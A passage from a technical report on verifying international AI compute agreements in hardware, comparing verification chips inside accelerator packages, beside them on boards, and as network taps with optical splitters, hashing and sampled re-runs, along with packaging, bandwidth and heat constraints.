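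But this would make home manufacture harder. Nvidia has reportedly asked its memory suppliers to have TSMC make the NVHBM base die at 3 nanometres (박, 2026, *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'*). Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, reports that Micron has confirmed TSMC will make its next-generation base die. A verification block in such a die would come from one of the world's most advanced factories, and the memory maker would then seal it under a stack of memory.

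Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, judging it "very difficult" to tap the communications of individual AI chips, whether on the connection to HBM or on a link between accelerators such as Nvidia's NVLink. A tap would require replacing or modifying cutting-edge hardware that carries terabytes per second. NVLink is also proprietary, and HBM shares a package with the processor. Even a successful tap would have to sample the data or process it immediately, because storage would fill up quickly. This is an engineering judgement and does not come from a failed attempt, but the assembly process supports it.

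### Who packages the verification die

Whoever packages the accelerator also packages any verification die inside it, as with a Caliptra block. A state that wanted to do this itself would need to package whole accelerators, which takes a supply of processor dies and HBM as well as a packaging plant. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS has comparable scale or yield. For now, a party that put verification dies inside leading accelerators would generally have to trust TSMC.

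Dividing the work between plants would not solve this. DIGITIMES's *Chinese manufacturers to benefit from CoWoS-like structures and TSMC order surplus* describes TSMC attaching the dies to the interposer and an outside assembly company mounting the result on a substrate. A state that did only the mounting would receive the verification die already soldered down and sealed in resin. With EMIB, the bridge is already in the substrate when the plant attaches the dies, so a state could perhaps buy such substrates and finish the packages itself. It would still need machines that can handle microbumps.

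Even if two rivals both had excellent packaging plants, only one plant could attach the dies in any given package, and the other rival would have to trust that plant or watch it. Putting the chips in separate packages avoids this problem, since each rival can package its own chip and fit it to the same board.

A state could at least detect whether a foreign plant had swapped its die for another. Petrie and Aarne discuss physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a secret key from tiny variations between chips. A state could record how its die responded to certain challenges, send it away for packaging, and repeat the challenges when the package came back. A substitute die should fail. But the test would not show whether the plant had altered the wiring around a genuine die to feed it false data.

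Williams and colleagues suggest protecting that wiring by making the interposer itself the trusted part. Their "active" interposer contains logic as well as wires. Monitors inside it check each memory request from the dies above and block any that those dies are not permitted to make. The dies cannot bypass the monitors, because the interposer carries all communication between dies. The interposer needs only a mature process, typically 65 or 90 nanometres, so they consider it realistic for a trusted domestic factory to make it. They report that one set of monitors slowed a general-purpose 64-core processor by about 4% on average, but an AI accelerator moves far more data between processor and memory.

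In the original version of this idea, *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), the vendor would mount the untrusted dies on the trusted interposer in its own plant or in a certified domestic one. Like the 28-nanometre FPGA built on an interposer, this design combines a mature node with advanced packaging. It works only if its owner has a trusted plant that can do such packaging.

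### Putting the logic on the accelerator die

The objection holds only if verification logic needs a die of its own. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator die, where they would need no interposer or bumps of their own. Each block performs some essential function, such as directing data to the right place, and stops when its allowance of operations runs out. Renewing the allowance requires a licence signed by an authorised party. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

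This design also makes die substitution much harder, because the verification logic and the accelerator are on the same piece of silicon. A plant could not swap one without swapping the other, and the substitute would have to perform like a leading accelerator. Petrie and Aarne mention that putting a guarantee processor on the main chip also makes it harder to divert accelerators before anyone has added the processor.

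The drawback is that the logic has to come from the same foundry as the accelerator, at the same leading-edge node. A state that wanted to make the logic at home would have to make AI accelerators at home too, which is harder than packaging them. To guard against a dishonest manufacturer, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. This approach needs no extra die, but it leaves the party relying on a foreign factory and on inspections.

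Some of the logic needed for verification may already be inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which have full access to the GPU and its memory controllers. New firmware might let these processors do verification without any change to the package. But the designs are proprietary, and the manufacturer would have to sign the firmware. Baker and colleagues also think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies.

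### Beside the accelerator on the same board

"Beside an accelerator" can also mean a few centimetres away on the same circuit board. A chip there has its own package and connects to the rest of the server through ordinary solder joints or a connector. It needs no interposer, although a fast chip may still need flip-chip packaging.

A chip outside the accelerator's package might even be able to read HBM. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia supports direct memory access by third-party devices, which lets a card in a PCIe slot read the accelerator's memory. PCIe carries only a small fraction of the traffic between processor and memory, so the card could take samples but not follow every exchange. DC-SCM, a server-management module, also connects through PCIe and might be configurable in the same way. This kind of access is the best reply to the objection, since a verifier could examine the memory's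 contents without putting anything in the accelerator's package.

A weakness of this reply is that the verifier would have to trust the route the data took. A PCIe reading passes through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify it. The DC-SCM shares this weakness because it sits off the main data path. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's Confidential Computing also blocked third-party devices from reading the memory, so Nvidia might have to change it.

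For outside developers, they prefer the network interface controller (NIC), which connects the accelerators in a server to the wider network. The NIC is on the main data path, so it handles the traffic itself instead of relying on data from another component, and it can also read HBM. They think a retrofit that replaces the NIC could be ready in two to four years if integration is straightforward. Operators can make such replacements, as Amazon was doing in its own Nvidia systems. But a NIC is a fast and complicated chip, and it misses anything that accelerators exchange over NVLink without using the wider network.

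A tamper-proof enclosure around the board could restore some of the protection a package provides, because the wires between the verification chip and the accelerator would be inside it. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures for anything from a single chip to a whole rack. A state could package its chip at home, fit it to the board and watch workers close the enclosure, all of which is closer to ordinary electronics assembly than to CoWoS. However, the enclosure would have to let out more than a thousand watts of heat per accelerator. Petrie and Aarne also think that state attackers can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they cannot say what an attack would cost per device.

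Nobody has yet shown how much security the accelerator's package would add. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether anyone can make PCIe readings of HBM more trustworthy, and whether a guarantee processor in the HBM or on the accelerator chip would be significantly better defended than one in the NIC. They also ask how hard it would be for an attacker who could falsify the memory readings, but not the network traffic, to fake a whole workload. If that is very hard, there would be little reason to put a treaty's verification chips inside the accelerator's package.

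## The case for checking at the network with each side's own chips

The third position relies on the fact that a state running a forbidden AI workload has to send instructions into the data centre and bring the results out. If a verifier can account for everything that crosses the data centre's boundary, it may not need to see what passes between an accelerator and its memory. The verification chips can then sit on network cables in their own packages, and each state can supply the ones it relies on.

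An earlier version of the scheme needed a network tap that both rivals trusted. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* instead uses passive optical splitters, glass parts that copy a signal and that both sides can inspect. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together. Each side then attaches its own electronics to its own copy of the signal.

### The Secure Gateway Device

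Cankaya and colleagues build their Secure Gateway Device around these splitters. It sits just inside the data centre, after the point where the operator removes the encryption used over the internet. All traffic in or out must pass through it. It works in five steps.

1. The two sides generate random numbers together. Each side's generator commits to a number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. Neither side controls the result. They do this in bulk beforehand so that the traffic does not have to wait.
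2. A component called an active warden cleans the traffic. Every packet has header fields that the sender can fill in fairly freely, which could carry a hidden message. The warden overwrites them, using the shared random numbers where the values must be unpredictable. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because timing can carry a message too. Both sides watch the cleaned traffic through splitters to confirm that the warden used the right values.
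3. The verifier's hash processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes out to the verifier.
4. The prover checks the hashes. A splitter gives it a copy of each one, and it can recompute them because it has the original traffic. The prover also controls a small device that re-sends the hashes at regular intervals, so that the hash processor cannot signal to the verifier through timing. The verifier watches that device through another splitter.
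5. Later, the verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover supplies the data to a secure facility, which checks that they produce the same hashes and re-runs the AI work to see whether it gives the recorded output.

The last step takes much less work than re-running everything. As with sampled devices, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is now the fraction of false records and *k* the number of random challenges. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, 3,200 challenges detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence, however much traffic the data centre handles. With 0.01% misreporting, the same number of challenges would detect it only about 27% of the time, and reaching 96% would take about 32,000.

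The prover has to keep its data long enough to answer a challenge. For a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of output would fill about 1,260 petabytes, and that the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the operator sends every token (a word or piece of a word) in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting.

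The largest remaining weakness is in the re-run. AI calculations can give slightly different results when repeated, and a verifier that tolerates these differences leaves some room for hidden information in the output. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work showing that operators can make the calculations exactly repeatable under fixed conditions, but they still rank this weakness as the main problem to solve.

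### A small trusted device and a fast untrusted one

The parties would still need to get powerful processors from somewhere to re-run AI work. Cankaya's solution splits each party's equipment in the secure facility into two parts. The "executor" is fast and untrusted, and could be an ordinary AI accelerator bought on the open market. The "instructor" is a minimal device that its owner trusts. It controls what the executor receives and checks what the executor sends back.

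Suppose the prover claims that a model, given a certain prompt, produced a set of intermediate numbers. The instructor gives the executor the model and the prompt but not the claimed numbers. The executor does the calculation, and the instructor compares the result with the claim. A compromised executor that had the claimed numbers could return them without doing the calculation, so withholding them means it has to calculate correctly to produce a match. This assumes that the prover has no hidden way to pass the numbers to the executor.

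The instructor itself only compares bits, manages memory, reads file headers and checks signatures. Cankaya thinks logic this small could be formally verified, meaning engineers could prove mathematically that it meets its specification. The closest precedent is TrustGuard, a research design in which a small "sentry" chip checks the work of an untrusted processor before any output leaves the machine. Its designers tested the sentry in simulation and prototyped it on an FPGA with only 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

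Cankaya recommends at least three such sets of equipment, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Nothing leaves the facility until the sets' outputs agree.

This division greatly reduces what a state must assemble at home. It could buy its executors from a foreign company, already packaged in a foreign plant, and package only the instructor at home. The instructor can also be fairly slow, because it works on samples after the event. If each hash covered 100 packets of 200 bytes, the 3,200 challenges would require 64 megabytes of recorded traffic, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry in under a minute. The prompts and other records needed for the re-run would add to this. Model weights are a bigger problem, because a terabyte would take more than nine days at that speed. A practical instructor would need a faster connection or some way to check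 the weights without handling all of them.

The network tap gets no such relief. It has to read every packet as it passes, at the full speed of the link.

### What packages the tap needs

Hashing uses little of an FPGA's logic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that twelve hashing circuits could together process about 410 gigabits per second using roughly 13% of the logic on a Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P, an AMD FPGA that costs about $4,000.

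But the KU15P is not simple to package. It is a 16-nanometre part, so it does not count as mature here, and AMD sells it only in flip-chip packages with more than a thousand solder balls. BittWare's IA-780i network card, also on Cankaya and colleagues' list of available hardware, uses an Agilex 7 FPGA. That chip needs advanced packaging even in the narrow sense, because Intel's silicon bridges join its main die to separate dies for its fast connections.

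Using an older process does not avoid the problem. Microchip's PolarFire FPGAs are 28-nanometre parts with serial connections that each run at up to 12.7 gigabits per second. Ten of these connections could receive the older kind of 100-gigabit link, which splits the data across ten lanes, but Microchip puts these FPGAs in flip-chip packages too. The serial connections on the wire-bonded versions of AMD's Artix-7 are too few and too slow to receive 100 gigabits per second. A state that wanted to package its own 100-gigabit tap would therefore probably need a flip-chip line, though not an interposer.

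Optical transceivers are harder to classify. A transceiver is a pluggable module containing a small circuit board with several chips. Its lasers, light detectors and amplifiers are often bare dies connected by gold wires, which shows that wire bonding can work at very high speeds if the wires are short enough. But assembling a transceiver takes more than the cheap, widespread process used for leadframe packages, because the plant also has to align the lasers with lenses or fibres to within a few micrometres or less.

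Faster transceivers also contain a digital signal processor, usually made on an advanced process and mounted as a flip chip. Cankaya considers the supply chain for this processor very hard to secure. Some 100-gigabit modules can do without it because they send four lanes of simple on-off pulses at 25 gigabits per second each. A treaty could require this older kind of link at the tap, leaving one fewer complicated chip to secure. The parties would still need a source for the lasers and other parts. Cisco's *optics for data center* (2026) describes a global supply chain for its signal processors, lasers and silicon photonics.

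There is some evidence that states will accept foreign FPGAs for sensitive work. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives the example of Infodas SDoT, a German network card approved for German, EU and NATO information classified as secret. The supplier loads the circuit design into the FPGA in a secure facility after manufacture, so a foreign factory or packaging plant handles only a blank chip and cannot know in advance which circuit to sabotage. Cankaya and colleagues make the same point but note that some parts of an FPGA, such as its external connections, are fixed, and a dishonest plant could still tamper with those. Germany's standard is looser than Cankaya's rule that a party should fabricate and assemble its own digital chips, and it seems more realistic for most countries.

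### Which parts a state could assemble simply

Data rates fall sharply after the hash processor. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so one hash for every 100 packets of 200 bytes is 625 times smaller than the traffic it covers. A full 100-gigabit link would produce about 160 megabits of hashes per second. With 10,000 packets per hash, this would fall to 1.6 megabits per second, which a very simple chip could handle. But larger groups mean that the prover has to supply more work for each challenge and the secure facility has to re-run it. Treaty negotiators could in effect accept more work per audit in exchange for simpler packaging.

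The demands on the random-number generators are also low. If a data centre opened 10,000 new connections a second and each needed 48 random bits, each side's generator would need to supply only about half a megabit per second. A chip that signed a periodic summary of the hashes would handle even less data.

| Component | Who relies on it | Likely package | Could it be a simple home-assembled chip? |
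|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Both sides, after inspecting it | None | It contains no chip |
| Random-number generator | Each side relies on its own | Leadframe with wire bonds | Yes |
| Signing chip | Verifier | Leadframe with wire bonds | Yes |
| Device that re-sends the hashes | Prover | Depends on how often hashes are sent | Probably, if each hash covers many packets |
| Instructor | Each side relies on its own | Wire bonds or flip chip | Possibly, if it does not have to handle all the model weights |
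| Hash processor | Verifier | Flip chip, sometimes with silicon bridges | Not at 100 gigabits per second |
| Active warden | Neither side alone, since both watch it | Flip chip, sometimes with silicon bridges | No, but it need not be |
| Optical transceiver | Whichever side's device it feeds | A module of several chips, some wire-bonded | No |
| Executor | Neither side | Advanced packaging | No, but it need not be |

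The packages in the table are inferences from similar products, since nobody has built the complete device. Even so, the hash processor and its transceiver are fairly clearly the main obstacles, because the verifier has to rely on them and neither is simple to package. The watching devices that each side uses to check the warden are probably obstacles too, since they have to read the same traffic.

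A state would need few of these fast chips if it put the taps at the outer edge of each data centre. Cankaya estimates that language-model output from a data centre with 200,000 accelerators would be only about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers would be enough. These would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the data centre's possible $9.3 billion cost. By the same ratio, all of the world's AI accelerators, which Cankaya estimates are equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H100s, would need around 11,000 FPGAs. A state might find it easier to supervise one batch of that size at an ally's flip-chip plant than to build its own plant.

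### Server-level and cluster-level taps

Moving the taps closer to the servers would require more taps, but each would handle less traffic. In Cankaya's example, a group of 32 servers with 256 accelerators would produce about 385,000 tokens per second at full use. At 250 bytes of data per token, this is 0.77 gigabits per second for the whole group, or an average of 24 megabits per second for each server.

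A much simpler chip could handle that volume, but not the speed of the cable, because a server's network link normally runs at tens or hundreds of gigabits per second even when it is mostly idle. A treaty could require a slow link between each server and the outside world. Gigabit Ethernet chips commonly come in wire-bonded leadframe packages, and a wire-bonded FPGA can hash a gigabit per second. With eight accelerators per server, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need about 12,500 of these taps, which would take more work to install and guard than a few fast taps at the edge. Loading a terabyte of model weights over a gigabit link would also take more than two hours, so operators would probably want to keep their storage inside the monitored boundary.

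Slow links might help verification anyway. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limiting the speed of links between accelerators separated training, which needs very fast links, from ordinary use. It describes network taps as a similar but "more involved" approach. Limiting speeds and hashing the remaining traffic could work well together, though the experiments covered only links between accelerators, not the connection to the outside world.

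Taps on the outside connection, whether at the server or at the edge, capture prompts, answers, files and management commands, but not how the accelerators produced an answer. To check that, the verifier needs taps on one of two internal networks. The storage network carries model weights and training data, so tapping it shows which models an operator loads. The compute network carries intermediate results between accelerators. Cankaya estimates that taps on these networks would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, compared with less than 0.01% at the edge.

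Training makes internal taps harder to avoid. When a data centre is only answering users, the verifier can draw the monitored boundary around a group of a few hundred accelerators, because little needs to pass between groups. In a large training run, many groups constantly exchange updates to the model. According to Cankaya, the verifier can then either enlarge the boundary to surround the entire training cluster, which leaves more activity unseen inside, or tap the internal links.

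In Cankaya's example, the links from one group of 256 accelerators to the others can carry about 205 terabits per second, more than 200,000 times the group's output to users and too much for any verifier to store. The proposal is to fit a passive splitter to every link and connect one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. Sampling 0.01% of the capacity would still produce 20 gigabits per second. The prover could not predict which link the verifier was watching, and the verifier can identify a large amount of work from a single captured update.

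Copper cables are also a problem because no passive splitter can divide an electrical signal in the same way. Accelerators in the same rack increasingly communicate over copper. To tap those connections, a verifier would need custom switch chips or extra electronics in the cable, both of which require the supplier's cooperation and at least a year before manufacturing. In an assessment last updated in April 2026, Cankaya expects future racks to be big enough to train models that were considered frontier systems at that time. Edge taps would still record the data entering and leaving such a rack, but not the traffic inside it.

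This gap is the best argument for a chip beside the accelerator. With the network approach, verifiers have to infer what work was done from the inputs, the outputs and a re-run, and that inference is only as reliable as their accounting of all the outgoing data.

### Guarding the site and testing the design

A network tap is useless if the prover can send data around it. The verifier must therefore know about every cable and prevent other communication, such as radio signals. Cankaya assumes that tamper-evident seals alone would not stop a capable state, and so relies on guards and cameras for this. Some of the monitoring equipment would also contain chips, but sensors and alarms handle little data, so their chips could use simple packages.

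The equipment for this may not be very expensive. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the monitored cluster. That estimate excludes the cost of guards and inspectors, and admitting them would also be politically difficult. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators can already build strictly partitioned data centres with one-way data links using proven technology. However, it aims to protect a data centre from outside attackers, while in a treaty the owner of the building may be the one trying to get data out.

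Taps also don't cover data centres that the verifier has not found. Cankaya treats finding them as a separate problem, to be solved by tracking chips and by other means.

Much of the hardware has a commercial precedent. The German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to capture and timestamp trading traffic, and Cankaya cites researchers who built a fast active warden from a programmable network switch. But the exchange trusts its own equipment, and the warden was designed for a setting where one party can trust it. There is little evidence for the harder claim, that rivals can check each other's devices at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their design in software at about 39 megabits per second, well under a thousandth of the speed of a 100-gigabit link.

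Hardware tests have started. According to Cankaya, the engineering firm Amodo Design has compared how different kinds of tap affect signal strength, reliability and delay, and is studying whether passive splitters work on the fastest internal links. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100s and publishes both the failures and the successes.

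*Fides*, an open-source software test of a packet-hashing tap, cites a status report in which Amodo graded most of the engineering work for this approach as not started or not on track. Cankaya notes that nobody has built an active warden into FPGA logic, which a treaty would probably require. Until someone does, the size of the FPGA it needs, and therefore of the package, will remain an estimate.

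## How much data each kind of package can carry

Whether a state can rely on chips in simple packages depends first on how much data those chips can take in, which is limited by the number of connections that fit on the die and the speed of each connection. A small wire-bonded chip can take in roughly 100 to 500 gigabits per second, and a large flip chip can take in tens of terabits per second. The HBM in one current accelerator carries more than 150 terabits per second.

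### How many connections fit on a die

A square die 3 millimetres on a side has a perimeter of 12 millimetres. One row of pads around it at a pitch of 60 micrometres can hold at most 12 / 0.06 = 200 pads, and slightly fewer in practice because the corners are awkward to reach. Some pads have to supply power and ground, and if those take half, about 100 remain for signals.

A pitch of 60 micrometres is realistic for a cheap process. J-Devices' *Copper Wire Bonding Data Sheet* (2015) gives it as the minimum for 20-micrometre wire on a thin pad, and lists copper wire as in volume production on 28-nanometre wafers. Thinner wire allows tighter spacing. *Fine pitch Cu wire bonding capability process optimization and reliability study* puts the production limit at about 40 micrometres, which would raise the total to 300. An IEEE packaging roadmap puts the finest single-row pitch at about 35 micrometres,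 where it has stayed for some time. Adding a second, staggered row of pads could nearly double the total at any of these pitches.

HBM needs far more. One stack of HBM3 has 1,024 data lines, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 gigabytes per second. HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 lines. The standard from JEDEC, which sets memory standards, allows up to 8 gigabits per second on each line, or about 2 terabytes per second for a stack. Samsung (2026) has begun mass production of HBM4 that runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per line, or about 3 terabytes per second for a stack.

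An accelerator has several memory stacks. NVIDIA's current accelerator, Rubin, has eight, and NVIDIA lists their total bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second. The company earlier announced 22 terabytes per second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. SemiAnalysis had reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach that target.

A bigger wire-bonded die would not solve the problem. One HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, which would need 123 millimetres of edge in a single row with one pad every 60 micrometres. The largest die that a lithography machine can normally print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, so it has only 118 millimetres of edge. The stack's power and control connections would need additional pads.

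Flip chip helps most on large dies, because the bumps cover the whole face. The IEEE roadmap gives a pitch of 130 micrometres for ordinary solder bumps, with no improvement projected through 2034. At that pitch, a die with sides of *s* millimetres has room for about (*s*/0.13)² bumps. The 3-millimetre die fits about 530 bumps, compared with 200 wires, and a 10-millimetre die fits about 5,900, compared with 667. On a die narrower than about 1.1 millimetres, a single row of wires gives more connections than bumps do, so the smallest security chips would gain little from flip chip.

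By this count, a 10-millimetre flip chip has more than enough bumps for an HBM4 stack, but the memory's microbumps are too close together for an ordinary substrate.

### How fast a bond wire can carry a signal

A bond wire has roughly one nanohenry of inductance per millimetre, and inductance opposes changes in current. The wire's impedance, in ohms, is 2π*fL*, where *f* is the frequency and *L* the inductance. A 2-millimetre wire therefore has an impedance of about 1.3 ohms at 100 megahertz and about 330 ohms at 26.6 gigahertz. Designers build many fast links around an impedance of 50 ohms, so the wire hardly matters at the lower frequency but is a serious obstacle at the higher one.

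The higher figure comes from a type of link common in AI data centres. A 100-gigabit lane sends about 53 billion symbols per second, each at one of four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits. The fastest pattern it can send alternates between two levels and completes a cycle every two symbols, which gives a frequency of 26.6 gigahertz.

A wire between a 50-ohm source and a 50-ohm receiver lets through a fraction 1/(1 + (2π*fL*/100)²) of the signal's power. The table compares a wire 2 millimetres long, which is typical in a moulded package, with one 0.3 millimetres long.

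| Signal | Frequency | Impedance of a 2 mm wire | Power a 2 mm wire lets through | Power a 0.3 mm wire lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow control signal | 100 MHz | 1.3 ohms | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Gigabit Ethernet over fibre | 0.63 GHz | 7.9 ohms | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| One lane of an older ten-lane 100-gigabit link | 5.2 GHz | 65 ohms | 70% | 99% |
| One 25-gigabit lane | 12.9 GHz | 162 ohms | 28% | 94% |
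| One 100-gigabit lane | 26.6 GHz | 334 ohms | 8% | 80% |

This model is rough at high frequencies because it treats the wire as a single isolated inductor. At 26.6 gigahertz the wavelength inside moulding resin is about 6 millimetres, so a 2-millimetre wire spans a third of a wavelength and the voltage varies along it. The model also omits the pads, which add capacitance, and any ground wire running alongside, which lowers the effective inductance. The real loss could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

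Designers can also compensate for a wire's inductance, *L*, by adding the right amount of capacitance at its ends. The wire then behaves much like 50-ohm cable up to a frequency of about 50/(π*L*). This limit is about 8 gigahertz for a 2-millimetre wire, which is too low for a 25-gigabit lane, and about 53 gigahertz for a 0.3-millimetre wire.

Makers of 100-gigabit optical transceivers routinely connect lasers to their driver chips with wires a few tenths of a millimetre long. Each lane carries 25.8 gigabits per second, and the makers test the finished modules for errors at full speed. Some 400-gigabit modules also use short wires, with lasers that send 53 billion symbols per second. The wires can be this short because the dies in these modules are bare and almost touch. In a leadframe package, the wire has to rise from the die, clear its edge and come down on the frame, so it is usually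 a millimetre or two long.

Leadframe packages can carry data faster than the security chips sold in them do. Texas Instruments sells a repeater, the DS125BR820, that boosts eight lanes of 12.5 gigabits per second each and comes in a 60-pin leadframe package. Its circuits compensate for high-frequency losses along the path. A purpose-built chip with ten similar inputs might therefore hash the data on an older ten-lane 100-gigabit link without flip-chip packaging, even though the FPGAs that can do this today come in flip-chip packages. Someone would have to design that chip, and it would be much more complicated than a repeater, which only amplifies the signal.

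The two limits together give a rough ceiling for the 3-millimetre die. If each of its 100 signal pads carried 1 gigabit per second, it could take in 100 gigabits per second. Faster signals usually need two wires each, so the same pads would carry 50 signals, which at 10 gigabits per second each would total 500 gigabits per second. One HBM3 stack carries 13 times that.

### Power and heat

A chip's temperature rise is its power multiplied by the thermal resistance of its package and cooling. A leadframe package with a metal pad soldered to a good circuit board typically has a thermal resistance of about 30 degrees Celsius per watt. If the air in the server is at 55 degrees and the die can withstand 125, the chip can use about 70/30 = 2.3 watts. A small package with legs and no metal pad might have a resistance of 100 degrees per watt, which allows 0.7 watts. Strong airflow would raise both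 power limits.

A flip chip has the back of its die facing upwards, where a heat sink can press against it. With a good fan-cooled heat sink, the total thermal resistance might be 0.5 degrees per watt, which is low enough to remove 140 watts of heat. Liquid cooling can remove much more.

None of this matters for a chip that signs power readings, but a fast tap could come close to the leadframe limit. A 28-nanometre receiver typically uses 200 to 300 milliwatts for each 25-gigabit lane, so receiving a four-lane 100-gigabit link would take about a watt, not counting the power used for hashing.

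Power delivery becomes difficult at about the same point. A fine bond wire can safely carry around half an amp. A 1-watt chip running at 0.9 volts draws 1.1 amps, which three wires can supply and three more can return. A 60-watt guarantee processor at the same voltage would draw 67 amps and need more than 130 wires in each direction. At a typical 0.15 amps per bump, a flip chip would need about 900 of the 5,900 bumps on a 10-millimetre die to supply and return the same current.

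### How far ordinary flip chip reaches

Network switch chips give a good idea of how much data a flip-chip package can carry without an interposer. Broadcom's first Tomahawk switch, from 2014, used ordinary flip chip and a 28-nanometre process, which is a mature node. It had 128 lanes of 25 gigabits per second, so it could take in 3.2 terabits per second. That is as much as 32 separate 100-gigabit links and about half the traffic of an HBM3 stack.

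The later Tomahawk 5 has 512 lanes of 100 gigabits per second on a single 5-nanometre die, so it can receive 51.2 terabits per second, more than two of Samsung's HBM4 stacks combined. Ordinary flip chip therefore covers much of the range of data rates between wire bonding and interposers, although the fastest flip-chip devices need a leading-edge factory.

JEDEC's new SPHBM4 standard narrows the rest of the gap by adapting HBM4 memory to standard organic substrates. It keeps HBM4's memory dies but puts them on a different base die, which combines the 2,048 data lines into 512 and runs each four times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* gives speeds of 22.4 to 46 gigabits per second per line, so a stack could reach 2.9 terabytes per second. The bumps can be more than 90 micrometres apart, and the memory can sit up to 20 millimetres from the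 processor.

Wire bonds would still be too slow. At a 60-micrometre pitch, 512 pads fit around a die about 8 millimetres square, but by the same rough model a 2-millimetre wire would let through only a tenth to a third of the signal's power at the speed required. HBM4 itself has fairly slow lines, but far too many of them for wire bonds.

SPHBM4 weakens the claim that a chip beside an accelerator's memory needs advanced packaging. A plant with a fine-pitch flip-chip line could put the processor, the memory and a verification die on one organic substrate, and SPHBM4's longer reach would leave more room for the extra die. The die would still have to match the memory's speed, and according to Tom's Hardware, circuits for 46 gigabits per second are very hard to build and flagship accelerators are likely to stay with ordinary HBM4 and its successors. Some SPHBM4 designs may still need advanced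 packaging. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, written by an executive at the chip-interconnect company Eliyan, notes that designers might keep a silicon bridge to join several processors even after moving the memory onto the organic substrate.

### What a chip could see from each place

The table lists the main places a verification chip could go. The rates are for one direction, except for HBM, where reads and writes share the same lines.

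| Place | Data rate | Simplest adequate package | What a chip there could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensor | 16 kilobits to 16 megabits per second | Leadframe with wire bonds | Energy use and the rough type of work |
| Server-management module | Up to about 1 gigabit per second | Wire bonds, on a leadframe or an organic substrate | Board power, temperatures and start-up software, and perhaps samples of HBM |
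| PCIe card | 2 gigabits per second on one slow lane, about 1 terabit on a full connection | Leadframe for the slow lane, flip chip for the full connection | The contents of HBM, if the accelerator permits access |
| Network card | 0.8 to 1.8 terabits per second | Flip chip | Traffic between servers, and samples of HBM |
| Link between accelerators (NVLink) | About 12 terabits per second per accelerator | Flip chip, probably on a leading-edge node | Intermediate results that accelerators in a rack exchange |
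| HBM interface | 16 to 24 terabits per second per stack, 154 for a whole Rubin | Interposer or silicon bridge, or flip chip with SPHBM4 | Everything the processor reads from or writes to memory |

The lower figure for the power sensor assumes a thousand 16-bit readings per second, and the higher one a million. Even the faster sensor produces less data than the serial connection on an ordinary TPM can carry. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements.

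Baker and colleagues suggest using such sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, then checking that the declared work adds up to that total. The sensor does not need to see any AI data, but the prover has to declare its work, and a separate trusted cluster probably has to re-run parts of it.

PCIe offers the widest choice of packages. Rubin has a 16-lane PCIe 6.0 connection, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. At full speed its signals reach 16 gigahertz, which calls for a flip-chip package. But two PCIe devices use the highest speed and the most lanes that both support, so a simple chip can connect through a single lane at the original 2003 speed and still receive about 2 gigabits per second. Intel's I210 network controller connects this way and comes in a 64-pin leadframe package. A slot may also be easy to find, since Petrie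 and Aarne note that each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 racks has eight slots for PCIe drives and that operators may not use them all.

Copying all 288 gigabytes of a Rubin's memory would take about 19 minutes through that slow lane and a little over two seconds through the full connection. The accelerator can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds, so a slow copy would mix data from many different moments unless the accelerator paused. The verifier could still check model weights, which stay the same while a model is answering users. It could not capture a consistent set of intermediate results, although it could copy a one-megabyte piece in about 4 milliseconds.

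Network cards are too fast for this kind of compromise. Petrie and Aarne give 800 gigabits per second for the ConnectX-8 card. NVIDIA lists 0.45 terabytes per second of network bandwidth per Rubin accelerator, counting both directions, which is 1.8 terabits per second each way. Wccftech reports that the newer ConnectX-9 uses 200-gigabit lanes with four-level signals. These lanes double the frequency again, to about 53 gigahertz.

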